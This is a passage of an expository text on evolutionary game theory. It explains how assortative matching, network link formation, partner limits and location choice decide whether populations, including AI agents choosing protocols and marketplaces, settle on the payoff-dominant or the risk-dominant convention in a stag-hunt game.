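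Much of the literature on assortativity is about the prisoner's dilemma, where assortativity is needed to make universal cooperation an equilibrium. Suppose that cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. With random matching, defecting always gives the higher payoff, so universal cooperation is not an equilibrium. With assortativity r, a cooperator's chance of meeting another cooperator is higher than a defector's by r, which adds 2r to its expected payoff. Cooperating therefore gives the higher payoff when r is above one half, whatever share of the population cooperates. In the running game, the good equilibrium exists even without assortativity, and the bad one also exists for any r below 0.75, so moderate assortativity only changes which of the two a noisy population favours.

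### What happens to an agent that switches

All these calculations assume that an agent starts meeting stag players as soon as it switches to stag. This would be realistic if a registry read the protocol version on each agent's current card and routed jobs accordingly. If the registry updated its records only once a month, an agent that upgraded early would spend up to a month playing stag against mostly hare players, and a short-sighted agent wouldn't upgrade.

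Even with instant updates, the model assumes that the first agent to switch to stag meets another stag player with probability r, although there is no other stag player to meet. Izquierdo and colleagues think this is probably the model's main drawback. If an agent can meet only agents that exist, a lone stag player earns 1 whatever r is, and all hare remains an equilibrium even when r is above 0.75. That equilibrium is very weak, though, because once a single agent has switched by mistake, the next agent to revise has a stag player to meet. At r = 0.8, it expects about 4.2 from stag and 4.0 from hare. The problem affects the error counts for lower values of r less, because they depend on what agents do once 40 or more others have switched.

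The same authors also analyse agents that look at a small sample of candidates and pick one of their own kind if they can. Everyone playing hare remains an equilibrium for any sample size, but by their formulas the share of stag players needed in the running game falls from 60% to 45% with samples of two, and to 13% with samples of ten. If agents prefer partners of the other kind, samples of two instead raise the share needed from 60% to 72%.

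Assortativity can also vanish when stag is rare if the matching system misreads some agents. Sobkowicz restates a model of Bergstrom's in which each agent has an imperfect label for its action and pairs with an agent that has the same label. If the labels are right 90% of the time, r is 0.64 when half the population plays stag, 0.39 when 10% do, and 0.07 when 1% do, because more than nine in ten of the agents labelled stag are then hare players. In the running game, stag does better than hare once about 30% of the population plays it, a big improvement on 60%. But the first few stag players still do badly, so everyone playing hare remains an equilibrium unless the labels are perfect.

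### Matching by vendor instead of by action

In the label model, an agent that changes its action usually gets a new label. Many features that could determine who meets whom don't change when the action does. Nax and Rigos, in *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas*, list genetics, preferences, locations and actions as possible matching criteria, and for AI agents we could add the vendor. If agents mostly deal with agents from the same vendor, like may meet like just as often, but the argument for stag no longer works.

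Suppose two vendors each supply half of the agents, and all of the first vendor's agents play stag while all of the second's play hare. With probability 0.5 an agent meets another from its own vendor, and otherwise it meets anyone at random. Stag players then meet stag 75% of the time and hare players meet stag 25% of the time, as they would with matching by action at r = 0.5. An observer who recorded only who met whom could not tell whether agents were matched by vendor or by action.

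But for a hare agent considering a switch to stag, the two kinds of matching lead to different choices. Under matching by action, switching would give it stag partners 75% of the time, so it would expect 4 from stag and 3.75 from hare, and it switches. Under matching by vendor, it would keep its current partners, three-quarters of whom play hare, so it would expect 2 from stag and 3.75 from hare, and it doesn't switch. If both vendors' agents had the same mix of actions, matching by vendor would have no effect. Every agent would meet stag players in proportion to their share of the population, and the threshold would be 60% again.

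Stag could establish itself with one vendor and spread from there, but hare can spread the same way with fewer errors, so a large population is still at hare for most of the long run. From all hare, 80% of one vendor's agents would have to err before the rest of them switched to stag, and then 47% of the other vendor's agents would have to err. From all stag, the switch to hare takes errors by only 53% of the first vendor's agents and then 20% of the second's. Separating the vendors completely wouldn't help either, because each would then be a randomly matched population of its own with the same 60% threshold.

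Labels matter more if agents lose payoff simply by dealing with the other group. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Wu (2018), in *The interplay of cultural intolerance and action-assortativity for the emergence of cooperation*, cite an earlier result by Bilancini and Boncinelli on coordination between a risk-dominant and a payoff-dominant convention. If the penalty for meeting someone from another culture is large enough, both conventions survive in the long run, one in each culture. The 2018 model adds such a penalty to a prisoner's dilemma with matching by action. When the penalty is large, everyone in one group cooperates and everyone in the other defects, because an agent that acts like its own group meets fewer outsiders. Matching by group alone can't produce this pattern, because agents then can't avoid outsiders by changing their actions.

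### Relatives who are also rivals

When offspring stay close to their parents, neighbours tend to be relatives and to behave alike. *Stochastic stability and the evolution of coordination in spatially structured populations* (2013) examines how this affects the long-run outcome of coordination games, using a biological model with continuous traits, mutation and chance fluctuations. Positive relatedness makes the payoff-dominant strategy more likely to be stochastically stable, even when that strategy isn't risk-dominant. The effect is in the same direction as in the table above.

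Neighbours also compete for space and resources, so the model scales relatedness to account for this. When competition is strong, the scaled relatedness is negative, and strategies that are neither payoff-dominant nor risk-dominant become more likely to evolve.

A small change to the running game shows how this can happen. In the previous section, agents who gave their partner's payoff a weight of λ settled on stag when λ was above 1/3. This matches the critical r because the condition for stag to be risk-dominant is the same with λ in place of r. We can therefore treat negative relatedness as a negative λ, so that an agent benefits when its partner does badly. If we raise the payoff of a failed stag from 1 to 2.5, all stag becomes both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, since an agent loses 2 by leaving all stag and only 1.5 by leaving all hare. Yet the population still settles on hare if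 λ is below −1/3, because agents then value doing better than their partners, and a hare player who meets a stag player gets 3 while the stag player gets 2.5.

The effect can be even stronger in large groups, where negative relatedness can turn a coordination game into a hawk-dove game. Each action then does best when it is rare, and a lasting mixture of the two evolves.

Pairing up unlike agents can't reproduce a constant negative r. Izquierdo and colleagues show that no way of pairing up a whole population can keep the index at the same negative value for every mix of actions. In a population of 90 hare players and 10 stag players, for example, at most 10 of the hare players can have a stag partner. So the result on negative relatedness is better read as a warning about competition between neighbours than about mixed pairs. AI agents that bid against each other for the same jobs might be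 in a similar position, if success depends on doing better than the agent next to them.

### When the population sets its own assortativity

So far r has been fixed in advance, but in Wu's (2016) *Evolving assortativity and social conventions*, agents choose it by majority vote. In coordination games, they vote either to segregate the two actions completely or to integrate them as much as possible. The payoff-dominant convention is always stochastically stable, and sometimes the risk-dominant one is too.

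Taking integration to mean random matching shows how both outcomes arise. In the running game, both types want segregation, because stag players earn 5 with their own kind, and hare players earn 4 with their own kind but 3 with stag players. Once r is 1, two agents that play stag by mistake can meet each other and earn 5. Any hare player would then do better by switching to stag, so a population in which everyone plays hare can very easily move away from it.

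The vote becomes contested if c rises from 3 to 4.5, because hare players then earn more from stag players than from each other. Hare players vote for integration, stag players vote for segregation, and the majority wins. When hare players are in the majority, matching is random, and stag would earn more than hare only if 86% of the population played it. When stag players are in the majority, they meet only each other and earn 5, while hare players earn 4. About half the population therefore has to err to leave either convention, so both are stochastically stable. Stag still does much better than it would if random matching were imposed from outside, where, with 101 agents, it would take 86 errors to leave all hare and only 15 to leave all stag.

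Nax and Rigos let matching evolve in social dilemmas, and they too find all-or-nothing assortativity. In *Social Connections and Cultural Heterogeneity* (Wu 2016), leaders rather than voters decide on the matching, which is based on groups rather than actions. The leaders of two cultural groups can work to strengthen ties among their own members, and this can allow both cultures to persist.

Assortativity can also arise without a central rule. In a model by Wang and Wu (2023), agents' preferences affect both whom they pair with and how they play, and the resulting payoffs determine which preferences spread. Preferences that combine a bias toward one's own kind with efficient play are evolutionarily stable, because agents with these preferences can force like to match with like and then maximise their joint payoff.

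## Choosing partners one link at a time

So far, agents have drawn their partners from a pool, sometimes with a higher chance of meeting their own kind. But many agents always deal with the same few others. An agent that handles a company's invoices, for example, may exchange messages only with the agents of its suppliers. Economists describe this as a network, in which a link joins two agents that play the game with each other. Each agent uses the same action with all its partners, and its payoff is the sum of what it earns from them.

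The shape of the network can change the long-run outcome even if the agents don't choose it. Jackson and Watts (2001) show this in *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games* with four agents who choose between actions A and B. Two agents get 3 each if both play A, 1 each if both play B, and 0 if their actions differ, so A is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. A is a best response for an agent when at least a quarter of its partners play A.

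If all four agents are partners of one another, a single error can take the population from all B to all A, because one A player is enough to convert the rest. Returning to all B takes three errors, because an A player switches only when all its partners play B. On a circle, where each agent has two partners, one error still leads to all A, and returning to all B takes two. In both networks, all A is the only stochastically stable state.

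In a star, one agent is the hub and the other three are linked only to the hub. They copy the hub's last action, so one error by the hub can move the population from A to B as easily as from B to A. Both conventions are therefore stochastically stable, even though B is worse by either criterion.

In the running game, a star network makes stag more common. Suppose 100 agents deal only with one orchestrator. If the orchestrator switches actions by mistake, the whole population will switch if enough agents follow before the orchestrator next revises its action. The orchestrator needs about 60 followers to keep playing stag, but only about 40 to keep playing hare. Its turn to revise is equally likely to come at any point in the order, so a switch to stag succeeds about 40% of the time and a switch to hare about 60%. As errors become rare, the population spends about 40% of its time with everyone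 playing stag, compared with almost none under random matching.

This depends on uniform errors. Jackson and Watts point out that, by a theorem of Young's, logit choice selects the risk-dominant convention on every fixed network.

### Links that one agent can open

*Network formation and social coordination* (Goyal and Vega-Redondo, 2005) studies which networks agents build when they can choose their partners, and which actions they play on them. Each agent can form a link without the other agent's consent, but every link has a cost. An agent that revises its choices can change its links and its action at the same time. The population coordinates on the risk-dominant action if the cost of a link is below a certain threshold, and on the payoff-dominant action if it is above.

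The threshold is easiest to derive in a variant from *Constrained Interactions and Social Coordination* (Staudigl and Weidenholzer, 2014), where only the agent that opened a link gets a payoff from it that depends on anyone's action. The paper's examples are following someone on Twitter and using another programmer's code in one's own project. Its results are illustrated with the payoffs of the running game and 101 agents.

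Suppose an agent sees s stag players and h hare players among the other 100, and each link costs γ.

If γ is below 1, every link is worth having, because even the worst meeting gives a payoff of 1. Everyone therefore links to everyone else, and the population settles on hare, as it does under random matching.

If γ is between 1 and 3, a stag player no longer wants hare partners, who earn it 1 and cost more than that. A hare player still wants everyone, since it gets 3 from a stag player and 4 from another hare player. With the best choice of partners,

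- stag pays (5 − γ)s;
- hare pays (3 − γ)s + (4 − γ)h.

Stag is better when 2s is greater than (4 − γ)h. In an evenly split population this means 2 > 4 − γ, so the balance tips at γ = 2. In general, stag wins the even split when b − c > a − γ, which gives the threshold

γ* = a + c − b.

The two sides of that inequality are the losses per partner from deviating alone. An agent that deviates from all stag still loses b − c = 2. An agent that deviates from all hare used to lose a − d = 3, because it kept playing stag against hare players. Now it can drop them and lose only the net value of its old links, 4 − γ each. Being able to drop partners therefore has the same effect on the comparison as raising the payoff of a failed stag from 1 to γ. We saw at the start that raising that payoff to 2 makes the two conventions equally risky.

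If γ is between 3 and 4, hare players don't want stag partners either. Players then link only with others who make the same choice, and stag players earn more per link. At a cost of 3.5, a link between two stag players is worth 1.5 and one between two hare players 0.5, so stag is better once a quarter of the others play it.

In an earlier version of the paper, Staudigl and Weidenholzer (2010) also consider linking costs between a and b, here between 4 and 5. At these costs, a hare player has no link worth keeping, and one agent that tries stag is enough to attract everyone else. If the linking cost is above 5, no agent links to another.

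A moderately high linking cost therefore helps agents coordinate on the better convention, because it gives stag players a reason to refuse hare players. When the linking cost is low, agents accept even a poor partner if it adds something to their payoff, and they end up with the mixture of partners that makes hare attractive.

In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's main model, the agent that receives a link also gets a payoff from the game. According to Staudigl and Weidenholzer, this changes the threshold but not the pattern. This payoff also raises a question about consent, because an agent ought to be able to cut a link that makes it worse off.

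### Links that need both agents' consent

Jackson and Watts study links of this kind. Their process has three steps, which repeat every period.

1. Chance picks one pair of agents. If they have no link, they form one if at least one of them gains and the other doesn't lose. If they have a link, either can cut it. Both assume that everyone will play as they did last period.
2. Chance picks one agent, which plays its best response to its current partners' last actions. An agent without partners responds to the average play of the whole population.
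3. Everyone plays the game with all their partners.

Link decisions and actions are both subject to errors, and the two error rates go to zero at the same speed.

When every link costs the same, Jackson and Watts's first proposition gives the following results for the running game with 101 agents.

If links cost less than 1, everyone links to everyone else, and the only stochastically stable convention is for everyone to play hare, as before. If links cost between 4 and 5, only links between stag players are worth having, and the only stochastically stable convention is for everyone to play stag.

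At costs between 1 and 4, both conventions are stochastically stable. To see why, suppose everyone plays hare and two agents switch to stag by mistake. Stag players lose by keeping hare partners at these costs, so the two cut every link except the one between them. Each now has only a stag partner, so stag is its best response. The pair can survive indefinitely if no one makes another error.

A third agent may later make the same error. If it revises its links before its action, it drops its hare partners and joins the pair. The group of stag players can grow this way, one error at a time, until only two hare players are left. When one of them makes the error and the link between them breaks, the last hare player has no partners, so it looks at the population average and switches to stag.

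A group of hare players can grow inside an all-stag population in the same way. It takes two errors to leave either convention, but once the population is divided, a single error can move it a step toward either convention. A divided population therefore doesn't last in the long run.

The payoffs hardly matter in this argument because the two groups are separate. It makes no difference that stag players earn 5 and hare players 4, or that hare does better in a mixed group. Mutual consent protects stag players from hare players without giving stag any particular advantage. As Jackson and Watts stress, even a convention that is neither payoff-dominant nor risk-dominant can survive. If two stag players got only 3.5 each instead of 5, all stag would be worse by both criteria, but it would still be stochastically stable at any linking cost between 1 and 3.5.

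The table compares the two models for 101 agents. The error counts are for one-sided links.

| Linking cost γ | Errors to leave all hare | Errors to leave all stag | Long run, one-sided links | Long run, mutual links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | Hare | Hare |
| 1.5 | 56 | 45 | Hare | Both |
| 2.5 | 43 | 58 | Stag | Both |
| 4.5 | At most 1 | 100 | Stag | Stag |

Staudigl and Weidenholzer report that Goyal and Vega-Redondo attribute the difference in the middle rows to timing rather than consent. In the one-sided model, an agent can change its action and all its partners at once. In Jackson and Watts's model, an agent changes either one link or its action at a time, and judges each change on the assumption that everything else stays the same.

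Suppose links cost 2.5 and 43 of the 101 agents play stag. With one-sided links, a hare player earns 107 from its best set of partners. It would earn 107.5 if it switched to stag and replaced all its partners with the 43 stag players, so it switches, and so do the other hare players. With mutual links, the same agent has 57 hare partners and earns 85.5. If it switched to stag while it still had those partners, its earnings would fall to −85.5. It can't find stag partners first either, because a stag player would lose 1.5 by linking to an agent that still plays hare. So it keeps playing hare, although it would earn more among the stag players.

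Which model fits AI agents better therefore depends on how they change partners. An orchestrator that chooses its workers anew for each job can adopt a protocol and find workers that use it at the same time. Jackson and Watts's model fits better if each new connection needs separate approval based on the protocol the agent currently uses.

Even among models with mutual links, the convention that agents settle on can depend on how link costs are defined. Jackson and Watts mention a model by Droste, Gilles and Johnson in which links to distant partners cost more than links to close ones. Agents in that model form neighbourhoods, and only the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable. Jackson and Watts advise caution about any general prediction from this literature.

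### A limit on the number of partners

In both models, every agent links to every other when linking costs are low. Real agents rarely have that many partners, because they have limited time and must maintain each connection. Staudigl and Weidenholzer therefore return to one-sided links and let each agent open at most k of them.

An agent chooses its action by working out the best set of partners for each action and comparing the total payoffs, which Staudigl and Weidenholzer call link-optimised payoffs. Suppose links are free, k is 10 and 8 of the other agents play stag. With stag, the agent would link to all 8 and to two hare players, and earn 8 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 42. With hare, it would link to 10 hare players and earn 40. So it switches to stag, although more than 90% of the population plays hare. If only 7 played stag, it would earn 38 from stag and stay with hare.

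Eight errors are therefore enough to move the agents out of the state where everyone plays hare. Moving them out of the state where everyone plays stag takes 93 errors, because as long as 8 of the other 100 agents still play stag, any agent can link to those 8 and keep playing stag. An agent that can have only a few links needs only a few partners who play stag and can ignore everyone else.

| Partner limit k, free links | Errors to leave all hare | Errors to leave all stag | Long run |
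| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 93 | Stag |
| 50 | 38 | 63 | Stag |
| 60 | 44 | 56 | Stag |
| 75 | 50 | 50 | Both |
| 90 | 56 | 44 | Hare |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | Hare |

The turning point at 75 comes from an agent that sees 50 stag players and 50 hare players. Whichever action it chooses, it first links to the 50 agents of its own kind and then fills its other k − 50 places with the other kind. Stag earns 1 more than hare on each of the first 50 links, and hare earns 2 more than stag on each of the rest. The totals are equal when k − 50 = 25. Staudigl and Weidenholzer's main theorem gives the general formula for an odd population of N and linking costs up to d:

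k* = ½(N − 1) × [1 + (b − a)/(c − d)].

The population settles on the payoff-dominant convention when the limit is below k* and on the risk-dominant one when it is above. For linking costs between d and c, γ replaces d, as in the comparison without a limit. At a cost of 1.5, the population settles on stag for any limit up to 83. At costs of 2 or more, it does so even without a limit below 100, except that the two conventions tie at a cost of exactly 2 when there is no effective limit.

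If k is at most 50, stag wins at every linking cost the theorem covers, from 0 to 4. Once k agents play stag, any agent can fill all its places with stag players and earn the highest payoff in the game, so leaving all hare takes at most k errors. Leaving all stag takes at least 100 − k errors, because too few stag players must remain to fill everyone's places. The argument doesn't depend on the other payoffs. Staudigl and Weidenholzer extend it to symmetric games with any number of actions, provided that one action is payoff-dominant, linking costs are low and the population is large.

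However, better coordination doesn't necessarily make the agents better off. Without a limit on partners, each agent in the running game plays hare with 100 partners and earns 400. With a limit of 75, it can earn at most 375, even if everyone plays stag. Staudigl and Weidenholzer's 2010 version contrasts this with a game in which two stag players get 11 each and two hare players get 7 each. In that game, a limit of 90 raises each agent's total from 700 to 990.

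These totals assume that each additional partner brings more work. If an agent has a fixed amount of work to divide among its partners, its total payoff depends on the average payoff per job, so ten good partners are better than a hundred mediocre ones. Staudigl and Weidenholzer use the same distinction to explain why models in which agents move between groups can favour stag even when moving is free.

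In another extension, Staudigl and Weidenholzer replace the fixed cap with rising costs, so that each further link costs more than the previous one. If even the hundredth link costs less than 1, everyone links to everyone, and a large population settles on hare. If the fifty-first link would cost more than 5, nobody keeps more than 50 partners, and the population settles on stag. Their result doesn't cover what happens between these two cases.

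### The same limit with mutual links

With mutual links, a limit on partners changes much less. Jackson and Watts's second proposition assumes that this limit is an even number, and in the running game it applies when the limit is at least four. If links cost less than 1, every agent reaches the limit and plays hare. If they cost between 1 and 4, all stag and all hare are both stochastically stable, and if they cost more than 4, only all stag is stochastically stable. These are the same conventions as without a limit.

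With ten partners each and free links, the population settles on stag if agents open links on their own and can change everything at once, but on hare if links need consent and change one at a time. In the second case, an agent whose ten places are taken by hare players would have to cut a link before adding a stag player, and it never cuts a free link that gives it a positive payoff. It therefore can't act on its preference for stag partners unless an error frees a place.

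The limit does affect which networks form. When only one action yields a payoff above the cost of a link and each agent can have two partners, a population divisible by three ends up in closed triangles. If one member plays the wrong action by mistake, the other two may drop it, but they have nobody else to link to, so they take it back once it returns to the right action. In a larger ring, the erring agent's two neighbours could link to each other and leave it out, so larger rings break up more easily.

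Rising link costs can favour stag even with mutual links. Jackson and Watts give an example with five agents, and the running game meets its conditions if an agent's first four links cost 0.5, 2, 3.5 and 4.5. Each stag player then wants four partners, so all five can link to each other. If one of them errs, the others drop it and it returns to stag, so leaving all stag takes two errors.

Hare players want only three partners each, because a fourth would take more from their payoff than the 4 it adds. Since five agents can't all have exactly three partners, someone always has fewer, and this lets single errors move the agents from hare to stag. The network first reorganises into a closed group of four and one outsider. If one of the four then plays stag by mistake, its partners drop it. It can then link to the outsider, and the two can form the first stag pair. From there stag spreads one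 error at a time, so all stag is the only stochastically stable convention.

### When agents cannot swap partners freely

The results that favor stag under one-sided links depend on how quickly agents can replace their partners. Suppose each agent in the running game has six partners, links are free, and an agent that revises its action can replace only some of its partners at the same time. Agents at a convention are indifferent about which others they link to, so the population can drift, without errors, into a state where everyone depends on the same few agents. If those few then switch actions by mistake, everyone else will still have some of them as partners after revising.

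When an agent can replace all six partners, it takes five errors to leave all hare but 96 to leave all stag. When it can replace only one or two, four errors are enough to leave either convention, and when it can replace three, five are enough. Both conventions are therefore stochastically stable when an agent can replace at most three partners. With four replacements, leaving all hare takes five errors and leaving all stag takes six, and that difference of one error is enough to select stag.

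The whole population can even settle on hare. Staudigl and Weidenholzer use a game in which two stag players get 9 each, two hare players get 7 each, and in a mismatch the hare player gets 6 and the stag player gets nothing. When each agent has six partners, the population settles on hare if agents can replace one or two at a time and on stag if they can replace four or five. If they can replace three, both conventions survive. Long contracts, or integrations that take weeks to build, could therefore cancel the benefit of having few partners.

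Unequal limits can make both conventions fragile. Staudigl and Weidenholzer consider 101 agents with free links. Two agents have a limit of one partner, and the others have limits of 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 100. If everyone plays hare and one agent switches to stag by mistake, it attracts the agents with a limit of one, who then play stag too. There are then enough stag players to attract the agent with a limit of two, then the one with a limit of three, and so on until everyone plays stag.

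A move back to hare starts at the other end, with the agent that has 100 partners. It can't avoid anyone, so it is the first to meet agents that play hare by mistake. If it switches, the agent with 99 partners faces one more hare player, and the switch can spread to agents with fewer and fewer partners. In the running game, the agent with 100 partners switches only after 40 errors, so stag still wins easily. But Staudigl and Weidenholzer show that a single error is enough in an extreme game where hare is the best response as soon as 1% of an agent's partners play it. In that game, two stag players get 200 each and two hare players get 199 each. When a hare player meets a stag player, the hare player gets 198 and the stag player gets nothing. Both conventions are stochastically stable in this game.

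Staudigl and Weidenholzer also put no limit on how many links an agent can receive. In the example with ten partners, eight agents that adopt stag by mistake would each have to accept links from almost everyone else. If each could accept only ten, most of the others could not link to them at first. Stag might still spread in stages, since each agent that switches to stag can accept links too, but that depends on how agents divide up the limited number of links. Staudigl and Weidenholzer leave this question for later work.

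Jackson and Watts's results depend on how often agents can revise their links relative to their actions. They assume that these rates are similar, and that errors in choosing partners are about as frequent as errors in choosing actions. They note that if links were much more rigid, agents might readjust their actions before the network had changed, and some of the reasoning would no longer apply.

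This can matter a great deal in the running game, even at the assumed rates. Suppose links cost 2.5 and two agents in an all-hare population of 101 switch to stag by mistake. Each has 99 hare partners and will return to hare unless it drops all of them before it next revises its action. If one randomly drawn link and one randomly drawn agent come up for revision each period, the chance that both agents drop all their hare partners in time is less than one in 10⁸⁰. Counting errors ignores this chance because it doesn't depend on the error rate, but a real population of this size would practically never move from hare to stag this way.

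## Choosing partners by moving between groups

An agent that moves from one marketplace to another drops all its old partners at once, whereas changing links one at a time can take a long time. In location models, each agent chooses a location and an action, then plays the game with everyone else at that location. It can't refuse to play with newcomers or keep partners who leave.

In *Competition Among Conventions*, Oechssler (1993) studied agents that make no errors and live in several towns. Each possible convention is already the custom in one of the towns. An agent that gets the chance to revise picks the town and action that together give the highest payoff, given what everyone is doing now. In the running game, stag earns 5 in the stag town and hare earns 4 in the hare town, so everyone ends up in the stag town, however few agents lived there at first. Newcomers play stag too, because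 hare would earn them only 3.

This assumes that a stag town exists. In a 1997 article, which Weidenholzer summarises, Oechssler let agents start with random actions instead. They were more likely to end up playing stag if there were many towns with few agents in each. Suppose 100 agents toss a coin for their first action, and each town settles on a convention before anyone moves. If they all live in one town, the chance that it settles on stag is less than 3%, because about 60 of them must start with stag. In a town of ten, seven stag players are enough. With ten such towns, the chance that at least one settles on stag is at least 84%, and everyone can then move there.

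Oechssler also allowed meetings between towns. With probability δ, an agent's partner comes from its own town, and otherwise from the whole population. If half the agents live in a stag town and half in a hare town, the expected payoff is 3 + 2δ in the stag town and 3.5 + 0.5δ in the hare town, so agents move to the stag town when δ is above one third. If only 10% live in the stag town, δ must be above 0.71. When δ is above 0.75, agents move to the stag town however small it is.

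The critical values of r were also one third and 0.75 when the matching rule depended on actions. A town works like a label that an agent can change together with its action, which it can't do with its vendor.

### A single error

If agents can make errors, a stag town doesn't have to exist at the outset, because a single agent can start one. *Local Conventions* (Ely 2002) showed that only efficient strategies survive in the long run when agents revise their action and location together. Weidenholzer describes a version with two locations, where each agent receives the average payoff from its meetings and an agent that is alone gets less than it would at either convention.

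Suppose all 101 agents are at the first location and play hare. One of them moves to the empty location by mistake and plays stag there. It has no partners, so it will go back if it is the next to revise. But if another agent revises first, that agent can earn 4 by staying or 5 by joining the newcomer and playing stag. It moves, and everyone who revises after it does the same until the hare location is empty. (If the hare players start out spread over both locations, they are indifferent between the two and drift until one is empty.)

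In most of the earlier models, a stag player surrounded by hare players switches to hare. In this model, the others move to join the stag player, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone to play stag at the old location.

Returning to all hare takes many more errors than leaving it. Weidenholzer counts the errors needed to make the remaining stag players switch where they are, which is about 40% of the population. But fewer errors are enough, because agents can also leave. If 25 agents play hare by mistake at the stag location, stag players there earn slightly less than 4. If one more agent plays hare at the empty location, the others can earn 4 by joining it. That makes 26 errors, compared with the single error it takes to leave all hare.

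Ely also considered agents who revise their actions more often than their locations. Even as moves become extremely rare by comparison, the share of stag play doesn't shrink to zero. Mailath, Samuelson and Shaked (1997) and Bhaskar and Vega-Redondo (2004) also studied location choice. Staudigl and Weidenholzer describe payoff-dominant conventions as the most likely outcome of such models.

Jackson and Watts object that the result depends on what a move involves. When an agent moves, it cuts all its old ties, forms new ones and switches its action at the same moment. People can rarely do this. A software agent might be able to if it can register with a new marketplace and install that marketplace's protocol on the same day, but not if it still has jobs to finish for its old partners.

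### Ten stag partners or ninety hare partners

Ely's model deducts nothing from an agent's payoff for moving, and the link models that selected hare deduct nothing for opening a link. Free choice of partners still leads to stag in Ely's model and to hare in the link models because, as we saw with partner limits, the models add up payoffs differently.

Take an agent that can join a group of ten stag players or stay with ninety hare players.

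| | Join ten stag players | Stay with ninety hare players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average payoff per partner | 5 | 4 |
| Total payoff over all partners | 50 | 360 |

Location models usually use the average payoff, so the agent joins the group of ten. Link models use the total, which is only 50 from the group of ten but 360 from the larger group. If links are free, the agent doesn't have to choose between the groups. It links to all 100 agents and earns 390 if it plays hare or 140 if it plays stag.

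So the payoffs matter more here than the difference between links and locations. Weidenholzer notes that Ely also tried a version with total payoffs and found cases in which the population settles on hare. The running game is one of them. With total payoffs and 101 agents, 45 must move to the empty location and play stag by mistake before anyone wants to follow, because 45 stag partners are worth 225 and the 55 remaining hare partners are worth 220. Leaving all stag takes only 40 errors, so the population settles on hare.

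Counting the average implies that one partner can fill an agent's whole day. Ely's path depends on this when the second agent joins the first. If an agent needs ten partners to keep busy, a stag location needs about eight agents before anyone gains by moving there. It then takes about eight errors, instead of one, for the population to leave all hare. That is still much easier than leaving all stag, but a new marketplace would need a small group of founders.

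### Locations that fill up

Ely's agents can always move to the location they prefer. Anwar (2002), in *On the Co-existence of Conventions*, dropped this assumption. His model has two locations, each with a maximum capacity and some agents, whom he calls patriots, who never move. Both features limit how many agents can gather at one location and therefore set a minimum number who remain at the other.

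The numbers below are for 200 agents playing the running game, with the same limits at both locations. "Split" means that agents at one location play stag and agents at the other play hare.

| Most agents at one location | Fewest at the other | Errors from all hare to split | Errors from split to all hare | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | 90 | 54 | 44 | All hare |
| 130 | 70 | 42 | 52 | Split |
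| 150 | 50 | 30 | 60 | Split |
| 190 | 10 | 6 | 76 | Split |

If each location can hold at most 150 agents, the other location can shrink to 50. This happens at some point while everyone plays hare, because agents are then indifferent between the locations and drift back and forth. If 60% of those 50 agents, or 30, play stag by mistake, the whole location switches to stag, and agents from the other location move in until it is full. Switching it back to hare then takes mistakes by 40% of 150 agents, or 60. A higher limit lets the stag location grow larger, which makes the switch harder to undo. When the limit is above 120, switching to stag takes fewer mistakes than switching back.

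The second location doesn't follow the first in switching to stag, although everyone there would rather be at the first. The 50 agents left there can't move, so they are in the same position as a population with random matching. They need 30 errors to switch to stag and only 20 to switch back.

How much the agents lose from this coexistence depends on the limit. With a limit of 190, all but ten agents play stag. With a limit of 130, more than a third are left playing hare. The hare location can empty completely only when there is no limit. Anwar points out that everyone then plays stag, as in Ely's model.

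The threshold of 120 assumes that all agents reconsider their actions every period. If some may keep their current actions instead, agents can leave a stag location once some there start playing hare, so fewer errors are needed to end stag play there. When a quarter of the agents at the location play hare, the payoff from stag falls below 4 and others begin to leave. Anwar's formula then gives a threshold of about 141, so with a limit of 130 the population would settle on hare everywhere.

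With more than two locations, a limit can be harmless. Pin, Weidenholzer and Weidenholzer (2017), in *Constrained mobility and the evolution of efficient outcomes*, find that this depends on whether the limits allow one location to be empty. If three locations have room for 120 agents each, one can be empty because the other two can hold all 200 agents. One error can then start a stag location in the empty one, and 120 agents gather there. The other 80 play hare and drift between the remaining two locations until one is empty, and a second error starts a stag location there too. Spare room therefore seems to matter more than the size of any one location.

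Other obstacles to moving do less harm. According to Weidenholzer, Dieckmann (1999) found that agents who imitate others can still reach efficient conventions when they observe play at other locations imperfectly and can't always determine where they will end up when they move. Restricted mobility did prevent efficient conventions in that study.

Capacity limits thus have the opposite effect to partner limits, as Staudigl and Weidenholzer remark. A partner limit reduces the number of stag players an agent has to find, while a capacity limit reduces the number of agents who can reach those players.

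### Who sets the limits

When the two locations have different limits, Anwar finds that agents at the location with the tighter limit play stag. Suppose the first location can hold 130 of the 200 agents and the second can hold 160. If agents at the first play stag, at least 70 agents are left at the second, and it takes 42 errors to convert them. If agents at the second play stag, as few as 40 are left at the first, and 24 errors can convert them. The population therefore spends nearly all its time with 130 agents playing stag, although 160 could play stag at the second location.

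This gives whoever runs a location a reason to restrict entry. A location with many patriots is more likely to end up playing hare, but its operator can offset this by capping its size, which keeps more agents at the rival location. If both operators do this, hardly anyone can move and everyone plays hare. In *Social Planners and Local Conventions* (Shi, 2011), two planners choose the limits before the agents play. If the planners care only about efficiency, the equal limits that Ely and Anwar assume are not stable. If they also care about the size of their own location, they block all movement, and the risk-dominant convention prevails everywhere. The operators of competing agent marketplaces would presumably care about size.

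### Telling local meetings from global ones

An agent may also behave differently in its own marketplace and outside it. *The structure of interaction and modes of reasoning can shape the evolution of conventions* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Zucchiatti, 2025) studies this with the same payoffs as the running game. In each period, all meetings are local with probability p and global otherwise. Agents play with everyone at their location in local meetings and with the whole population in global ones. Fine reasoners can tell the two apart and choose an action for each. Coarse reasoners know how often each kind occurs but must use one action for both.

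A fine reasoner treats local and global meetings as separate games. The global game is random matching, which favours hare, and the local game is Ely's model, which favours stag. A coarse reasoner doesn't distinguish the two games, so it has to compromise between them.

When p is below one third, the two types live apart in the long run. Fine reasoners play stag locally and hare globally, while coarse reasoners play hare in every meeting and earn 4. A coarse reasoner that joined the fine reasoners and played stag would earn 5 locally and 1 globally, or 1 + 4p on average, which is more than 4 only if p is above 0.75.

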